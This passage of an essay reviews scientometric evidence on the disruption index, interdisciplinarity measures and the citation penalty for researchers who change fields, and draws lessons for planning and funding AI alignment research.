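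*Nature* published both sides in August 2026. Vincent Ginis, who led the critics, says in an announcement from his university, VUB in Brussels, that almost the entire decline disappears after correction. He doesn't claim that science is becoming more groundbreaking. The critics' published comment has a more cautious title, in which faulty data "can partially drive" the decline. Park says in an announcement from his business school, INSEAD, that the decline remains large under the critics' own model.

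Missing reference lists can't explain the negative link between atypicality and disruption, because Li and colleagues used only papers with recorded references. Incomplete lists could still distort it. In the first example, suppose the database had missed one of the paper's references, and 10 of the 20 papers in group $b$ cited only that one of its references. The omission would move those 10 papers to group $a$ and raise the score from 0.4 to 0.6.

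Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli raised another objection in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023). Reference lists have grown over the decades, and a longer list is more likely to include a very highly cited paper, which makes $c$ so large that the score approaches zero, whatever $a$ and $b$ are. Lin and colleagues answer that length has no effect of its own once you control for the share of citing papers that also cite the references and for the citation count of the most-cited reference. This seems to concede most of the objection, since Petersen's team had argued that longer lists lower the score by bringing in highly cited references.

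The period over which citations are counted also matters. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) found that larger groups of authors looked less disruptive, but that after adjustment for reference lists and citations, groups of ten or more looked slightly more disruptive than single authors. Lin and colleagues got the opposite result with the same model when they counted citations over ten years or more rather than five, because small teams gain recognition slowly.

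*The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) questions whether the index measures innovation. A paper with only three citations scores 0.33 if two of the citing papers don't cite its references, the third does, and no other papers do. Using data from a 2026 study in *Science*, Larrègue and Gingras found that Iraq and Nigeria had the largest shares of papers with positive scores, at 57.5% and 56%, compared with 26.9% for China. They suggest that authors in small or underfunded research systems may cite local work instead of the international literature, which the index can't distinguish from a breakthrough. They also cite a 2026 study in which disruption scores didn't correlate with researchers' assessments of their own work.

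That study and the 2019 survey needn't conflict. The survey asked people for the most striking papers they could think of, and an index can pick out famous extremes but still be useless for ranking ordinary papers.

An ordinary paper's most-cited reference often isn't a rival. One of Li and colleagues' examples is a paper on bird migration whose most-cited reference is a general statistical method. The migration paper's score of 0.00005 shows that it didn't displace the method, but not whether it changed what ecologists think about migration. Similarly, many alignment papers on language models cite the Transformer paper, which has more than 50,000 citations, so their scores would mostly reflect whether they had displaced the Transformer.

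According to Leibel and Bornmann's review, *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (2023), some versions of the index reduce this problem. One ignores a paper's most highly cited references. Another counts a later paper as relying on the original paper's sources only if it cites at least five of them. Every version still needs years of citations, so nobody can use the index to choose among today's alignment agendas.

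### Two kinds of alignment researcher

The distinction between extending and replacing is still useful to people planning projects, because the two aims call for different preparation.

A researcher who is good at training probes and wants to use them on a new problem, such as detecting when a model believes it is being tested, is extending an established method. She should look widely for problems, because the value of the project depends on finding people whose current tools don't work. She also needs a collaborator who knows the new problem well, and she should keep the method as conventional as possible so that others can tell whether the probe or some other change produced the result. The obvious test is whether her probe does better than the simplest alternative, such as asking the model. People who use her work will probably cite it alongside earlier work on probes, which would give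 it a low disruption score but do her no harm.

A researcher might think that sparse autoencoders are the wrong way to break down a model's activity. If Li and colleagues are right, he would do better to start by learning the method thoroughly and finding out where it fails than by reading neuroscience in search of an unusual combination of ideas. Google DeepMind's team has already reported practical tasks on which the method did badly. His alternative has to do the same job on those tasks, because a critique alone won't stop people from using sparse autoencoders.

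He should probably also aim to produce a method. Among highly cited papers, Li and colleagues found that new methods were more disruptive than new theories, though only by about five percentile points. AE Studio's preference for techniques that make models more capable as well as safer follows similar reasoning, since developers are more likely to abandon a familiar technique if switching doesn't make their models less capable.

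The two researchers also need different funding. Li and colleagues found that the most disruptive papers were more likely than the most novel ones to go unnoticed for years before being heavily cited. A two-year grant that depends on early citations would therefore suit the second researcher particularly badly. The probe researcher can't count on quick recognition either. Wang and colleagues, who measured novelty by whether a paper cited pairs of journals that had not been cited together before, found that highly novel papers were also slow to gain recognition.

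None of this shows that replacing an idea is the better aim. Researchers who attacked a dominant approach and were wrong mostly left little-cited papers or none, so the landmark cases can't show how often such attempts succeed. Safety work also differs from the contest between the double helix and the triple helix, because a developer can use several safeguards at once. If probes and chain-of-thought monitoring miss different kinds of bad behaviour, a model is safer with both, and a paper that persuades people to add probes does a lot of good without replacing anything.

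Before spending years on a replacement for sparse autoencoders, a sceptic could ask several people who use them what result would make them stop. If they can name one, the sceptic will know which experiment to run first.

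## Interdisciplinary research: output, citations and funding

Work on replacing sparse autoencoders can stay within machine learning, but AE Studio's proposal that leading neuroscientists work with interpretability researchers needs two disciplines. The proposal therefore relies on the fourth premise, that people or teams who cross fields can capture the gain from unusual combinations. Research on interdisciplinary work tests this premise more directly than studies of unusual references do, because some of it follows scientists as well as papers, measuring how much they publish and whether they win grants.

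### Variety, balance and distance

Scientometricians usually judge how interdisciplinary a paper is by three properties of its reference list. Variety is the number of disciplines the paper cites. Balance is how evenly it divides its references among them. Distance, often called disparity, is how different those disciplines are. Researchers generally calculate distance from citation habits, so two disciplines that cite much the same literature have a distance near 0, and two that share almost no sources have a distance near 1.

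The Rao-Stirling score combines all three properties. If $p_i$ is the share of a paper's references that belong to discipline $i$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between disciplines $i$ and $j$, the score is

$$\sum_{i\neq j}p_i\,p_j\,d_{ij},$$

where the sum includes every pair of different disciplines twice, once in each order. As *Journal Maps, Interactive Overlays, and the Measurement of Interdisciplinarity* (2013) recounts, Rao proposed the formula in 1982 for use in mathematical biology, and Stirling suggested in 2007 that it could measure diversity in science and technology. It is still a standard choice. The team behind *Scientific tools and Innovation* (2026), for example, used it to score papers across 252 subfields.

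Suppose a paper takes half its references from machine learning and half from statistics, and the distance between the two fields is 0.2. Its score is $2\times0.5\times0.5\times0.2=0.1$. If the second half came from psychology instead, at a distance of 0.8 from machine learning, the score would be $2\times0.5\times0.5\times0.8=0.4$.

Now suppose the paper takes 28 of its 30 references from machine learning and two from psychology. The score is $2\times\frac{28}{30}\times\frac{2}{30}\times0.8$, which is also about 0.1. So a paper with a few references from a distant discipline gets the same score as one split evenly between two neighbouring disciplines, although Uzzi et al. would expect very different results from them.

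*Diversity and Interdisciplinarity* (2018) makes a related objection, that the formula can't distinguish three properties because it has only two factors, the shares and the distances. If every distance were 1, a paper that cited two disciplines equally would score 0.5, the same as a paper that took two thirds of its references from one discipline and a sixth from each of two others. Researchers who use only the combined score can therefore miss effects of the individual properties that cancel each other out.

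The scores also depend on how each team sorts journals into disciplines and on details of the calculation. The average was about 0.25, 0.37 and 0.62 in three of the studies described below, so a score of 0.4 would be above average in two of them and below average in the third. *Interdisciplinarity and research on local issues* (2013) describes the score of a single article as too noisy to be reliable.

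### Effects on scientists' output and citations

*Prominent but Less Productive* (Leahey, Beckman and Stanko, 2015; journal version 2017) is the most detailed study of the drawbacks of interdisciplinary work for the scientists who do it. The study followed 854 scientists at 52 American research centres that work with industry, covering about 32,000 articles they had published up to 2005 and the citations to those articles up to 2010. The researchers measured how interdisciplinary each scientist's work was by averaging a slightly different form of the Rao-Stirling score over the scientist's papers.

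A rise of 0.1 in the average interdisciplinarity score was associated with 7.7% fewer papers over a career and 6.9% more citations. (Leahey, in *Outcomes and Impacts of Interdisciplinary Research*, later put the figures at 9.6% and 6.2%.) A scientist at the 80th percentile of the score published 24 papers and received 297 citations, compared with 26 papers and 253 citations for one at the 20th percentile.

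But publishing less also tends to reduce a scientist's citations. When Leahey and colleagues included this indirect effect, the overall effect of interdisciplinary research on citations was slightly negative. They couldn't say whether the trade-off is worthwhile, since that depends on what an employer or funder rewards.

Better or worse scientists might be more drawn to interdisciplinary work, so Leahey and colleagues also compared each scientist's output across years and citations across papers. Scientists published fewer papers in years when their work was more interdisciplinary, and their more interdisciplinary papers received more citations than their others. But scientists might have turned to interdisciplinary projects at times when they would have published less anyway.

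Citations also varied more for interdisciplinary papers. Among the 647 scientists who had at least two papers on each side of the median interdisciplinarity score, the standard deviation of citations was 30.4 for the more interdisciplinary papers and 24.2 for the rest. A wider spread can put many interdisciplinary papers among the most cited even if the average gain is small. *Do interdisciplinary research teams deliver higher gains to science?* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Di Costa, 2018) describes a study in which the most-cited papers were more interdisciplinary in over 90% of disciplines.

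The loss of output and most of the gain in citations depended on the distance between the disciplines a scientist combined. When Leahey and colleagues replaced the score with a count of the disciplines a scientist had cited, the loss of output disappeared and the gain in citations shrank. The count is a weak test, because a scientist who writes more papers will cite more disciplines. But when the researchers adjusted for the number of disciplines in each paper, only the score that included distance still predicted the results. Combining chemical with civil engineering apparently reduces output only a little, while combining chemical engineering with anthropology reduces it more.

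Most of the lost time seems to come before a paper reaches a journal. Scientists who worked repeatedly with the same colleagues lost less output. In a survey covering 68 recent papers, members of interdisciplinary teams reported somewhat poorer communication and more trouble coming up with ideas, though with so few papers these differences could be due to chance. Leahey also describes interviews with 18 humanities scholars who retrained in a second field after tenure. One said "It looks like I went into a coma or something" about the gap in their publications.

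The finding about repeat collaboration is probably the most useful one for an alignment team. A machine-learning group that brings in a neuroscientist for a single paper has to learn to work with them and gets only one paper from that effort. The same collaborators would probably find their third paper much easier.

Leahey and colleagues also found that the loss of output was small or absent in fields where interdisciplinary work is common, such as the life sciences. Alignment may be such a field, because it is young and its researchers come from many backgrounds. But all 854 scientists in the study had published and belonged to research centres, and they were older and more productive than scientists in general, so people with less support may lose more output.

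### The dispute over distance

Leahey and colleagues found that distance raises citations, but other researchers who have studied the question disagree, sometimes with data on millions of papers.

In *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact*, Larivière, Haustein and Börner (2015) divided science into 554 subdisciplines and placed them on a map. Whenever one of 9.2 million papers cited two subdisciplines, they recorded the pair and compared the paper's citations with those of other papers that cited each subdiscipline. They sorted the pairs into ten groups by distance. Papers citing the closest pairs received 26% more citations than expected, and papers citing the most distant pairs received 72% more. In computer science and electrical engineering, the figures were 25% and 146%, with a dip at intermediate distances.

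These percentages are averages over pairs of subdisciplines, which makes them look better than the results for papers. A paper that cites two subdisciplines contributes one pair, while a paper that cites ten contributes 45. Papers that cite many subdisciplines also receive more citations, so they raise the averages for nearly all the pairs. Larivière and colleagues did not adjust for the number of authors or references. They note that a few highly cited pairs account for most of the rise among the four most distant groups, where the median barely changed.

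In *Does Interdisciplinary Research Lead to Higher Citation Impact?*, Yegros-Yegros, Rafols and D'Este (2015) studied 62,408 articles from 2005 in cell biology, electrical engineering, food science and one branch of physics. They measured variety, balance and distance separately and counted citations over five years, relative to each field's average. After adjusting for the number of authors and institutions, international collaboration and country, they found that articles with more variety tended to get more citations, while those with more balance or distance tended to get fewer. The Rao-Stirling score had no detectable effect because the separate effects cancelled out.

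Typical differences in distance mattered less than a third as much as typical differences in variety. Even so, Yegros-Yegros and colleagues conclude that cautious, "proximal" interdisciplinarity leads to more citations and that bold, "distal" interdisciplinarity does not. They suggest that distant combinations may fail more often because the partners struggle to understand each other, or may succeed but go unappreciated because readers can't follow them. Citation counts don't show which explanation is right, and a funder would respond to the two quite differently.

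*Interdisciplinarity and Impact* (Wang, Thijs and Glänzel, 2015) compared 646,669 articles from 2001 with others in the same journal, adjusting for length and the number of authors and references. Articles one standard deviation above average for the distance between the fields they cited received about 2% fewer citations than otherwise similar articles after three years, but about 6% more after 13 years. According to *Journal Publications in Medicine* (2025), later research also found that interdisciplinary papers tend to gain recognition slowly and be cited for longer.

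All these studies except Leahey's mainly compare papers by different people. *The interdisciplinarity dilemma* (Fontana, Iori and colleagues, 2022) compares each researcher's papers with one another, using 23,926 articles by 6,105 researchers at the University of Florida. It counts citations over five years and adjusts for field, year, number of authors and the researcher's standing at the time. As Yegros-Yegros and colleagues also found, papers with more variety received more citations, while those with more balance or distance received fewer.

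The estimates imply that, compared with an average article, one that is a standard deviation higher on variety receives about 26% more citations. For balance the figure is about 20% fewer, and for distance about 5% fewer. (Fontana and colleagues say that a 10% rise in balance costs 35% of citations. But their calculation adds one to the balance score first, so the rise they describe is about two standard deviations.)

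The table sets the four studies that measured distance on its own side by side.

| Study | Articles compared | Citations counted over | Variety | Balance | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larivière and colleagues | 9.2 million, all fields | up to 13 years | more citations | not measured | more |
| Yegros-Yegros and colleagues | 62,408, four fields | 5 years | more | fewer | fewer |
| Wang, Thijs and Glänzel | 646,669, all fields | 3 years | fewer | no clear effect | fewer |
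| Wang, Thijs and Glänzel | the same articles | 13 years | more | fewer | more |
| Fontana and colleagues | 23,926, one university | 5 years | more | fewer | fewer |

### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement about distance matches differences in how long researchers counted citations. Distance went with fewer citations in every count over three or five years, and with more in every count that could run to 13 years. Leahey and colleagues' result fits this pattern too, since they counted citations up to 2010 for papers that went back decades. Nobody has shown that time explains the whole disagreement, but Fontana and colleagues could easily check by counting again, since even the newest of the Florida articles, from 2013, have now had 13 years to be cited.

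The results also depend on adjustments for differences such as the number of authors. In the data that Yegros-Yegros and colleagues used, distant papers received slightly more citations before these adjustments and fewer after them. Larivière and colleagues made no such adjustments. They also counted a pair of subdisciplines the same way whether a paper cited the second one twice or twenty times, so a paper with two references to a distant field counts as support for long distances even if its other references are quite conventional.

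Another problem is that citation habits differ between fields. In *On the relationship between interdisciplinarity and scientific impact*, Larivière and Gingras (2009) studied all the papers published in 2000 in a large database and found that papers citing heavily cited fields tend to pick up citations from those fields. So a philosopher who cites machine learning will probably look successful by the standards of philosophy, while a machine-learning researcher who cites philosophy may look slightly unsuccessful. Neither result would be much evidence of how well the work combines the two fields. Larivière and colleagues tried to correct for this by comparing each paper with others that cited the same subdisciplines, but the other studies mostly compared papers with others in their own field or journal.

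Estimates of variety's effect can also be confounded, because papers with long reference lists usually cite more disciplines and tend to receive more citations. Fontana and colleagues did not adjust for the length of the reference list in their main estimates. Wang, Thijs and Glänzel did, and found that one standard deviation more variety was associated with only about 1.5% more citations after 13 years, so citing more disciplines probably has a small effect in itself.

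The finding about balance is the best supported. In all three studies that measured balance, papers that divided their references evenly among disciplines received fewer citations, though Wang, Thijs and Glänzel found no clear difference in their three-year count. The studies used different data, adjustments and definitions of a discipline, and Uzzi et al. reached much the same conclusion with another method.

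Larivière and Gingras found that papers with almost no references outside their own discipline, and papers with almost only such references, tended to be cited less in every discipline. *Role of Interdisciplinarity in Computer Sciences* (2017) reports the same for computer science, the discipline closest to most alignment research. The two studies disagree on which mix between these extremes is best, and neither can show how moving toward it would affect a particular author's citations.

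Technical alignment papers are also harder to score for interdisciplinarity than most. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues could match 93% of the references in cell biology to a discipline, but only 55% of those in electrical engineering. They had to drop more than a quarter of the engineering papers because too few of their references matched. Journal databases cover engineers' conference papers and much alignment work poorly. An alignment paper might score low only because the database lacks the psychology or machine learning papers it cites.

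A more important uncertainty is why the citations come late. A distant combination might be useful from the start but take readers ten years to accept, or it might need ten years of further work to become useful. Citation counts would look the same in both cases. In the first, a developer could act on the idea long before the citations arrived, but in the second, the idea might come too late for anyone who expects advanced AI within a few years.

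Citations can also miss practical benefits. *On the relationship between interdisciplinarity and impact* (Molas-Gallart, Rafols and Tang, 2014) studied 15 British investments in social science and found that interdisciplinarity was neither necessary nor sufficient for benefits to society. Projects that combined distant disciplines did seem more likely to bring such benefits, because they focused on a problem and worked closely with the people it affected. Fifteen cases can't settle the matter, but the finding may be relevant to alignment research, much of which also aims to change what people outside the discipline do.

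### Peer review and funding

Interdisciplinary researchers often complain that reviewers don't understand their work. *Not real or too soft?* (2025) describes a survey of software-engineering researchers in which 14 participants gave examples of reviewers who lacked the expertise to judge a paper. One participant wrote, "Even ML familiarity is hard to find." Some participants also said a grant panel drawn from several disciplines is hard to satisfy.

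Leahey and colleagues found little sign in publication records that journals are harder on interdisciplinary papers. Among 711 articles from two journals, time under review was unrelated to how interdisciplinary an article was. Among preprints by some of the 854 scientists in their study, those that journals eventually published were, if anything, more interdisciplinary than those still unpublished. The preprint comparison is useful because it includes papers that no journal had accepted, though only a small number and only those the scientists chose to post.

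*Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) suggests why both accounts could be right. The paper distinguishes a study's topic, the question it addresses, from its knowledge base, the work it draws on. It argues that reviewers notice an interdisciplinary topic more easily and are more likely to penalise it, while varied references show that the authors know the relevant literature. According to the University of Michigan's announcement (Hindi, 2025), papers with an interdisciplinary knowledge base were more likely to be published, but papers with interdisciplinary topics were not. Leahey and colleagues scored only references, so they couldn't have seen a penalty for the topic. An alignment researcher who borrows from psychology may therefore have an easier time getting published if the paper asks a question that reviewers already recognise as machine learning.

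Grant applications are a better place to look for a penalty, because funders keep records of rejected proposals. In a 2016 paper in *Nature*, Lindell Bromham, Russell Dinnage and Xia Hua used Australian records and found that interdisciplinary proposals were consistently less likely to win funding. *A measure of knowledge flow between specific fields* lists earlier work that also suggests a penalty, including a study by Porter and Rossini, who blamed the lack of an established group of peers to judge such proposals.

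A lower success rate doesn't prove that reviewers are biased. Interdisciplinary proposals may be weaker on average, perhaps because the applicants know one of the disciplines less well, or because some applicants add a second discipline to please the funder. Before the Australian study, researchers had mostly relied on interviews. *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research* (2011) notes that quantitative studies had not firmly confirmed the bias that interviewees described. One survey found no evidence that Britain's 1996 assessment of university research had discriminated against interdisciplinary work.

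The lower success rate needn't last for a whole career. Fontana and colleagues summarise a 2021 study by Sun and others of 44,419 grants from British research councils. It found that researchers who did interdisciplinary work had less impact at first but eventually won more grants and more money. Because the study covered only awarded grants, it describes the later careers of people who had already won at least one, whereas the Australian study measured a proposal's chance of success.

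In a smaller sample at the University of Florida, Fontana and colleagues found that researchers who cited more disciplines won more grants but earned lower salaries. These are correlations, and the number of grants won doesn't measure the success rate. Someone who applies five times with a 15% chance each time will win more grants on average than someone who applies three times with a 20% chance. Interdisciplinary researchers may win more grants because they have more programmes to apply to.

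Leahey and Sondra Barringer found that universities with more interdisciplinary centres and departments later published more interdisciplinary papers and won more interdisciplinary grants from the NIH. They found no such effect for grants from the US National Science Foundation, which tend to depend less on one university's facilities. They also found no effect on measures of research quality such as the number of highly cited researchers, papers in *Nature* and *Science*, or major prizes. An alignment funder that pays for a new interdisciplinary centre should therefore expect more interdisciplinary work, but not necessarily better work.

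An interdisciplinary project doesn't always need an interdisciplinary grant. In *Interdisciplinary Papers Supported by Disciplinary Grants Garner Deep and Broad Scientific Impact*, Park, Maity and colleagues (2026) report on papers that are funded by a single discipline but reach beyond it, a combination that fits the evidence on balance. A researcher who wants to use psychology to study language models could apply to an ordinary machine-learning programme, with a proposal that machine-learning reviewers can judge, and recruit a psychologist as a long-term collaborator.

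## Changing fields: the cost to researchers who move

A machine-learning researcher and a psychologist can write a paper that combines their fields while each keeps working in their own. Many people in alignment have instead trained in physics, philosophy or neuroscience and then moved to problems whose literature they hadn't read. The fourth premise, that people or teams who cross fields can capture the gain from unusual combinations, may hold for collaborators but not for researchers who move.

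### How far a paper is from its author's earlier work

Hill, Yin and colleagues, in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, which *Nature* published in 2025, call such a move a pivot and measure it paper by paper. They count a new paper's references to each journal, which gives a list of numbers, or vector, $R_{\text{new}}$. They do the same for everything the author published in the previous three years, which gives $R_{\text{past}}$. The pivot is one minus the cosine similarity of the two:

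$$\Phi=1-\frac{R_{\text{new}}\cdot R_{\text{past}}}{\|R_{\text{new}}\|\,\|R_{\text{past}}\|}.$$

A score of 0 means the paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as the author's recent work, and a score of 1 means it cites none of them.

The interpretability paper described earlier has 28 references from machine learning and two from neuroscience. Assuming for simplicity that each field has a single journal, the paper's pivot is 0.003 for an author who had previously cited only machine learning and 0.93 for a neuroscientist who had previously cited only neuroscience. Its mix of sources is equally unusual in both cases, but only the neuroscientist has changed fields.

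The real examples include three authors who published on COVID-19 in 2020. One had studied bat viruses and the coronavirus that causes MERS, and scored 0.18 for a paper on isolating the new virus. Another had worked on immune responses to HIV and influenza vaccines and scored 0.51. The third had modelled urban crime and scored 0.95 for a paper on forecasting the epidemic.

### The pivot penalty

Hill and colleagues scored the size of the pivot in 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015. Hits, meaning papers in the top 5% for their field and year, made up 7.4% of the papers with the smallest pivots and 2.2% of those with the largest. They found the same decline in 1.72 million US patents, which they scored by technology class instead of journal. It also appeared in 93.5% of the 153 fields with at least 20 papers, and in most fields it has become steeper over time.

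Large pivots were even rarer among the top 0.1% of papers than among the top 10%, and at every threshold in between, a small-pivot paper was three to seven times as likely as a large-pivot one to reach it. These data therefore don't support making a large pivot for a better chance of an extraordinary hit, even for researchers who would accept worse odds of an ordinary one.

Papers that stay in an author's broad field score about 0.5 on average, and papers that move into a new one score about 0.7. From this difference, Hill and colleagues estimate that changing fields lowers the chance of a hit by roughly 40%.

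Preprint data also partly avoid the survivorship problem, because preprint servers keep papers that no journal publishes. Of 1.07 million preprints from 2015 to 2018, nearly all those with the smallest pivots became published articles within five years, compared with two-thirds of those with the largest. If the same held for the main sample, the hit rate for the largest pivots would fall from 2.2% to about 1.5% of papers written. The paper's supplement gives this reduction as two-thirds, but its formula gives one-third. The preprint data still omit projects that never reached a draft.

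COVID-19 gave scientists an unusually good reason to change fields. Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* describes a study that compared 83,000 papers on the disease with 2.63 million other papers from 2020. There had been little time for the papers to collect citations, so the researchers judged each one by how often its journal had published hits before. COVID-19 papers did better than average, but this advantage shrank the further their authors had moved. Larger moves went with worse results in 89% of fields for other papers, but in only 60% for COVID-19 papers.

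Alignment may now be in a similar position, with much public attention and many newcomers. A newcomer's first alignment paper could get more citations than any of their earlier papers, but fewer than it would have if their earlier work had been closer to alignment.

### Whether the move causes the loss

People who make large moves may differ from people who don't. To remove lasting differences such as talent, Hill and colleagues compared each researcher's papers with one another. This reduced the gap between the smallest and largest pivots from 5.2 percentage points to about 3.9, based on figures in Physics World. So perhaps a quarter of the original gap comes from lasting differences between researchers.

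Reputation explains some of the rest. A researcher who publishes somewhere new loses the editors and readers who know their name. In a sample of 3.7 million author-paper records, the penalty was 26% smaller among papers by the same person in the same journal. That reduction also reflects the effect of ending up in a less prominent journal, so it doesn't measure reputation alone. About three-quarters of the penalty remained even when the papers reached the same audience.

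Hill and colleagues also studied retractions, which give researchers who were building on the retracted paper an outside reason to change direction. They matched 18,505 researchers who had cited a later-retracted paper more than once, but hadn't written it, with researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the affected group's pivots rose by 0.037 relative to the matched group, and their hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points.

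This is good evidence that being forced to move hurts, but the size of the effect is hard to believe. If the change of direction were the only cause, a full pivot from 0 to 1 would lower the chance of a hit by 19 points, and few researchers have a hit rate that high. A smaller version of the study, on 843 psychologists who had repeatedly cited findings that failed to replicate, gives an impossible 112 points. These researchers had probably lost something else too, such as the results their next papers depended on.

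### Objections from a published evaluation

The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, commissioned an evaluation of the working paper. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025) reports the evaluator's concerns that the paper hadn't explored the benefits of pivoting enough, that rewards might come late, that journals' preferences might have changed, and that its measure of pivoting used journals when it could have used fields.

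The published version deals with the last of these fairly well. Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis with 154 fields in place of some 40,000 journals and still found a penalty. They also partly address timing, since the penalty is similar whether they count citations over two, five or ten years. The main analysis counts all citations up to the time of the study, which gives the oldest papers decades to catch up. In the research on interdisciplinarity, papers that cite distant fields did seem to catch up, so moving to a new field and combining fields differ here too.

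But the reward for changing fields can also come in a later paper. Suppose a physicist moves into biology, spends four years on mediocre papers and then writes a famous one. By then her recent references are all from biology, so the famous paper counts as a small pivot and its success is attributed to staying in the same field. Hill and colleagues found much the same penalty when they compared papers with an author's whole earlier output, which partly addresses this problem, but her four years in biology would still lower the famous paper's pivot score. A better test would follow movers for ten years and compare their total output with that of similar people who stayed.

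The concern about benefits is the hardest to answer with citation data, because when an outsider's paper persuades a field to adopt a better method, most of the benefit goes to other people. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) blames the penalty on scientific incentives. Incentives surely discourage people from moving, but lack of knowledge is a simpler explanation for why papers by the same author in the same journal do worse when they draw on less familiar sources.

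The measure is also less reliable for alignment because databases treat each year's conference proceedings as a new journal. A machine-learning researcher who always cites the latest conference papers therefore seems to be pivoting constantly. The three largest fields without a penalty were all small branches of computing. Hill and colleagues suspect that the proceedings are responsible, and the larger computing fields showed the usual penalty. Still, an individual alignment researcher's score is weak evidence of how far they have moved.

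### Moving at the start of a PhD

The penalty exists even among authors in their first three years of publishing, but it may be smaller for people who move before they have published anything. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) covers 171,347 PhD applications to a large public university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's last degree was in a different subject from the programme.

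After adjusting for grades, test scores and other differences, the average pivot lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points from a base of 15%, about as much as a 0.06-point lower grade average would. Students who pivoted and enrolled graduated at a 10.7% lower rate at any given time. Their early publications and citations were similar to other students', and they were no more likely to be in the top fifth of their cohort on either measure.

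So the penalty for moving early seems small, but it may be larger than it looks. Committees may have admitted only the pivoters who were strong in other ways. The measure of distance is also crude, since the most common "larger" pivot was from physics to astronomy, two closely related fields.

A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field appeared to cut the admission penalty by about three-quarters. This reduction was not statistically significant on Xiang and colleagues' main measure, but it was on both of the others they tried. Such a letter may reassure the committee, or applicants who can get one may already have done some research in the field.

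### Outsiders who succeed

*Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023) is one of two large studies that seem to contradict the pivot penalty. It found that the papers with the most impact came from scientists who published for readers in a field distant from their own.

The study covers nearly 20 million biomedical papers, along with physics papers and US patents. Shi and Evans trained a statistical model on which keywords and which cited journals tend to appear together, and used it to predict the following year's combinations. They counted a paper as surprising if the model gave its combination a low probability. To find out where surprising work came from, they measured how unusual a mix of journals each author had published in, how unusual the team's combined mix was, and how far the team's usual journals were from the one that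 published the paper. They call this last distance an expedition.

Expeditions predicted success best. Biomedical papers with the longest expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be in the top 10% by citations. Long expeditions were also associated with a higher chance of a hit when the authors' careers and the mix of the team were ordinary. For patents, expeditions made no clear difference. All these papers had passed peer review, and Shi and Evans say their results don't show causation. They also define a hit by comparing papers from the same year, so some of the advantage may come from authors moving from rarely cited fields to heavily cited ones.

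*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) provides stronger causal evidence by studying the deaths of scientists. It identifies 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active and compares 3,076 subfields in which they had worked with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who lived. Software defined each subfield by the wording and keywords of its papers, without using citations or collaborations.

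After a star died, papers in the subfield by the star's former co-authors fell by about 21%. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%, and the rise was concentrated among papers that went on to do well:

| Eventual citations of the paper | Change in papers by people who had never worked with the star |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% (could be chance) |
| Second quarter | +1% (could be chance) |
| Third quarter | +3% (could be chance) |
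| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield. They worked on its central topics but drew on sources from outside it and mostly didn't cite the star. Their papers didn't overturn the subfield, at least as measured by the disruption index.

The stars don't seem to have deliberately excluded outsiders. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on an NIH grant panel, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders didn't want to challenge a leading figure, since entry rose most after the deaths of the most accomplished stars. Entry rose less where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels or held much of the funding, though these are only correlations.

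### Why both can be true

Part of the conflict comes from different measures of distance. The pivot score depends on what an author cites, and the expedition score on whom the author writes for. If the neuroscientist writes a machine-learning conference paper that has 28 references to neuroscience and two to machine learning, her expedition is long, but her pivot is 0.003 because she is using what she already knows. If she instead learns the conference's literature and bases the paper on it, the expedition is just as long, but the pivot is 0.93.

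If that account is right, outsiders do well when they apply their existing expertise to a new problem and badly when they have to replace it. The account is uncertain because Shi and Evans also found that when scientists publish in a journal, they cite journals close to it about five times as heavily as distant ones. Many outsiders presumably adopt the new field's sources too. Scoring the same papers both ways would show how many succeed without adopting them.

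The outsiders who arrived after a star's death may not have moved far. The subfields in Azoulay and colleagues' study are tiny, averaging about 77 papers up to the year the star died. A yeast biologist who switches to another question about yeast could be a complete outsider to such a subfield while citing nearly the same journals as before.

Outsiders can also write many of a field's best papers even if most of them would have done better in their old fields. Suppose 50 insiders each have a 6% chance of writing a hit on some problem, and 200 outsiders each have a 3% chance. On average, the insiders produce three hits and the outsiders six. If every outsider would have had a 6% chance in their old field, each has halved their chance by moving, but the problem has still gained six hits on average. Funders who care about the problem can therefore reasonably want researchers to move even when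 researchers who care about their careers reasonably want to stay.

### Teams, repeat collaboration and small steps

In Hill and colleagues' data, larger teams and teams with new members wrote more hit papers, but larger pivots were still associated with fewer hits in every kind of team. Taken at face value, this means that working in such a team improves everyone's chances of a hit but doesn't remove the disadvantage of moving further from earlier work.

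The measure may be unfair to mixed teams, however, because it averages all the authors' pivots. If the neuroscientist and a machine-learning researcher write the interpretability paper together, their scores of 0.93 and 0.003 average to 0.47, about the same as an ordinary paper. The paper would get that score whether the neuroscientist supplied only the two references and the idea behind them or made the far greater effort of retraining for three years.

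Working with the same people again should reduce how far a researcher moves with each new paper. After a few joint papers, perhaps half of the neuroscientist's recent references would be to machine learning, and another paper like the first would be a pivot of 0.24 for him. The research on interdisciplinary scientists is consistent with this, since those who kept the same collaborators lost less output.

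Smaller moves also seem to carry a smaller penalty. In the one-journal example, moving directly from neuroscience to machine learning is a pivot of 1, while moving in two stages, with a few years of evenly mixed papers in between, gives two pivots of 0.29. Within individual careers, the penalty for a new paper is about 4 to 5 percentage points per full pivot, so each stage would carry a penalty of between 1 and 1.5 points. However, papers with evenly mixed sources, like those from the years in between, tend to get fewer citations. Dashun Wang, one of the leaders of the pivot study, suggests in Physics World that people who move should anchor new work in the conventions of either the old field or the new one.

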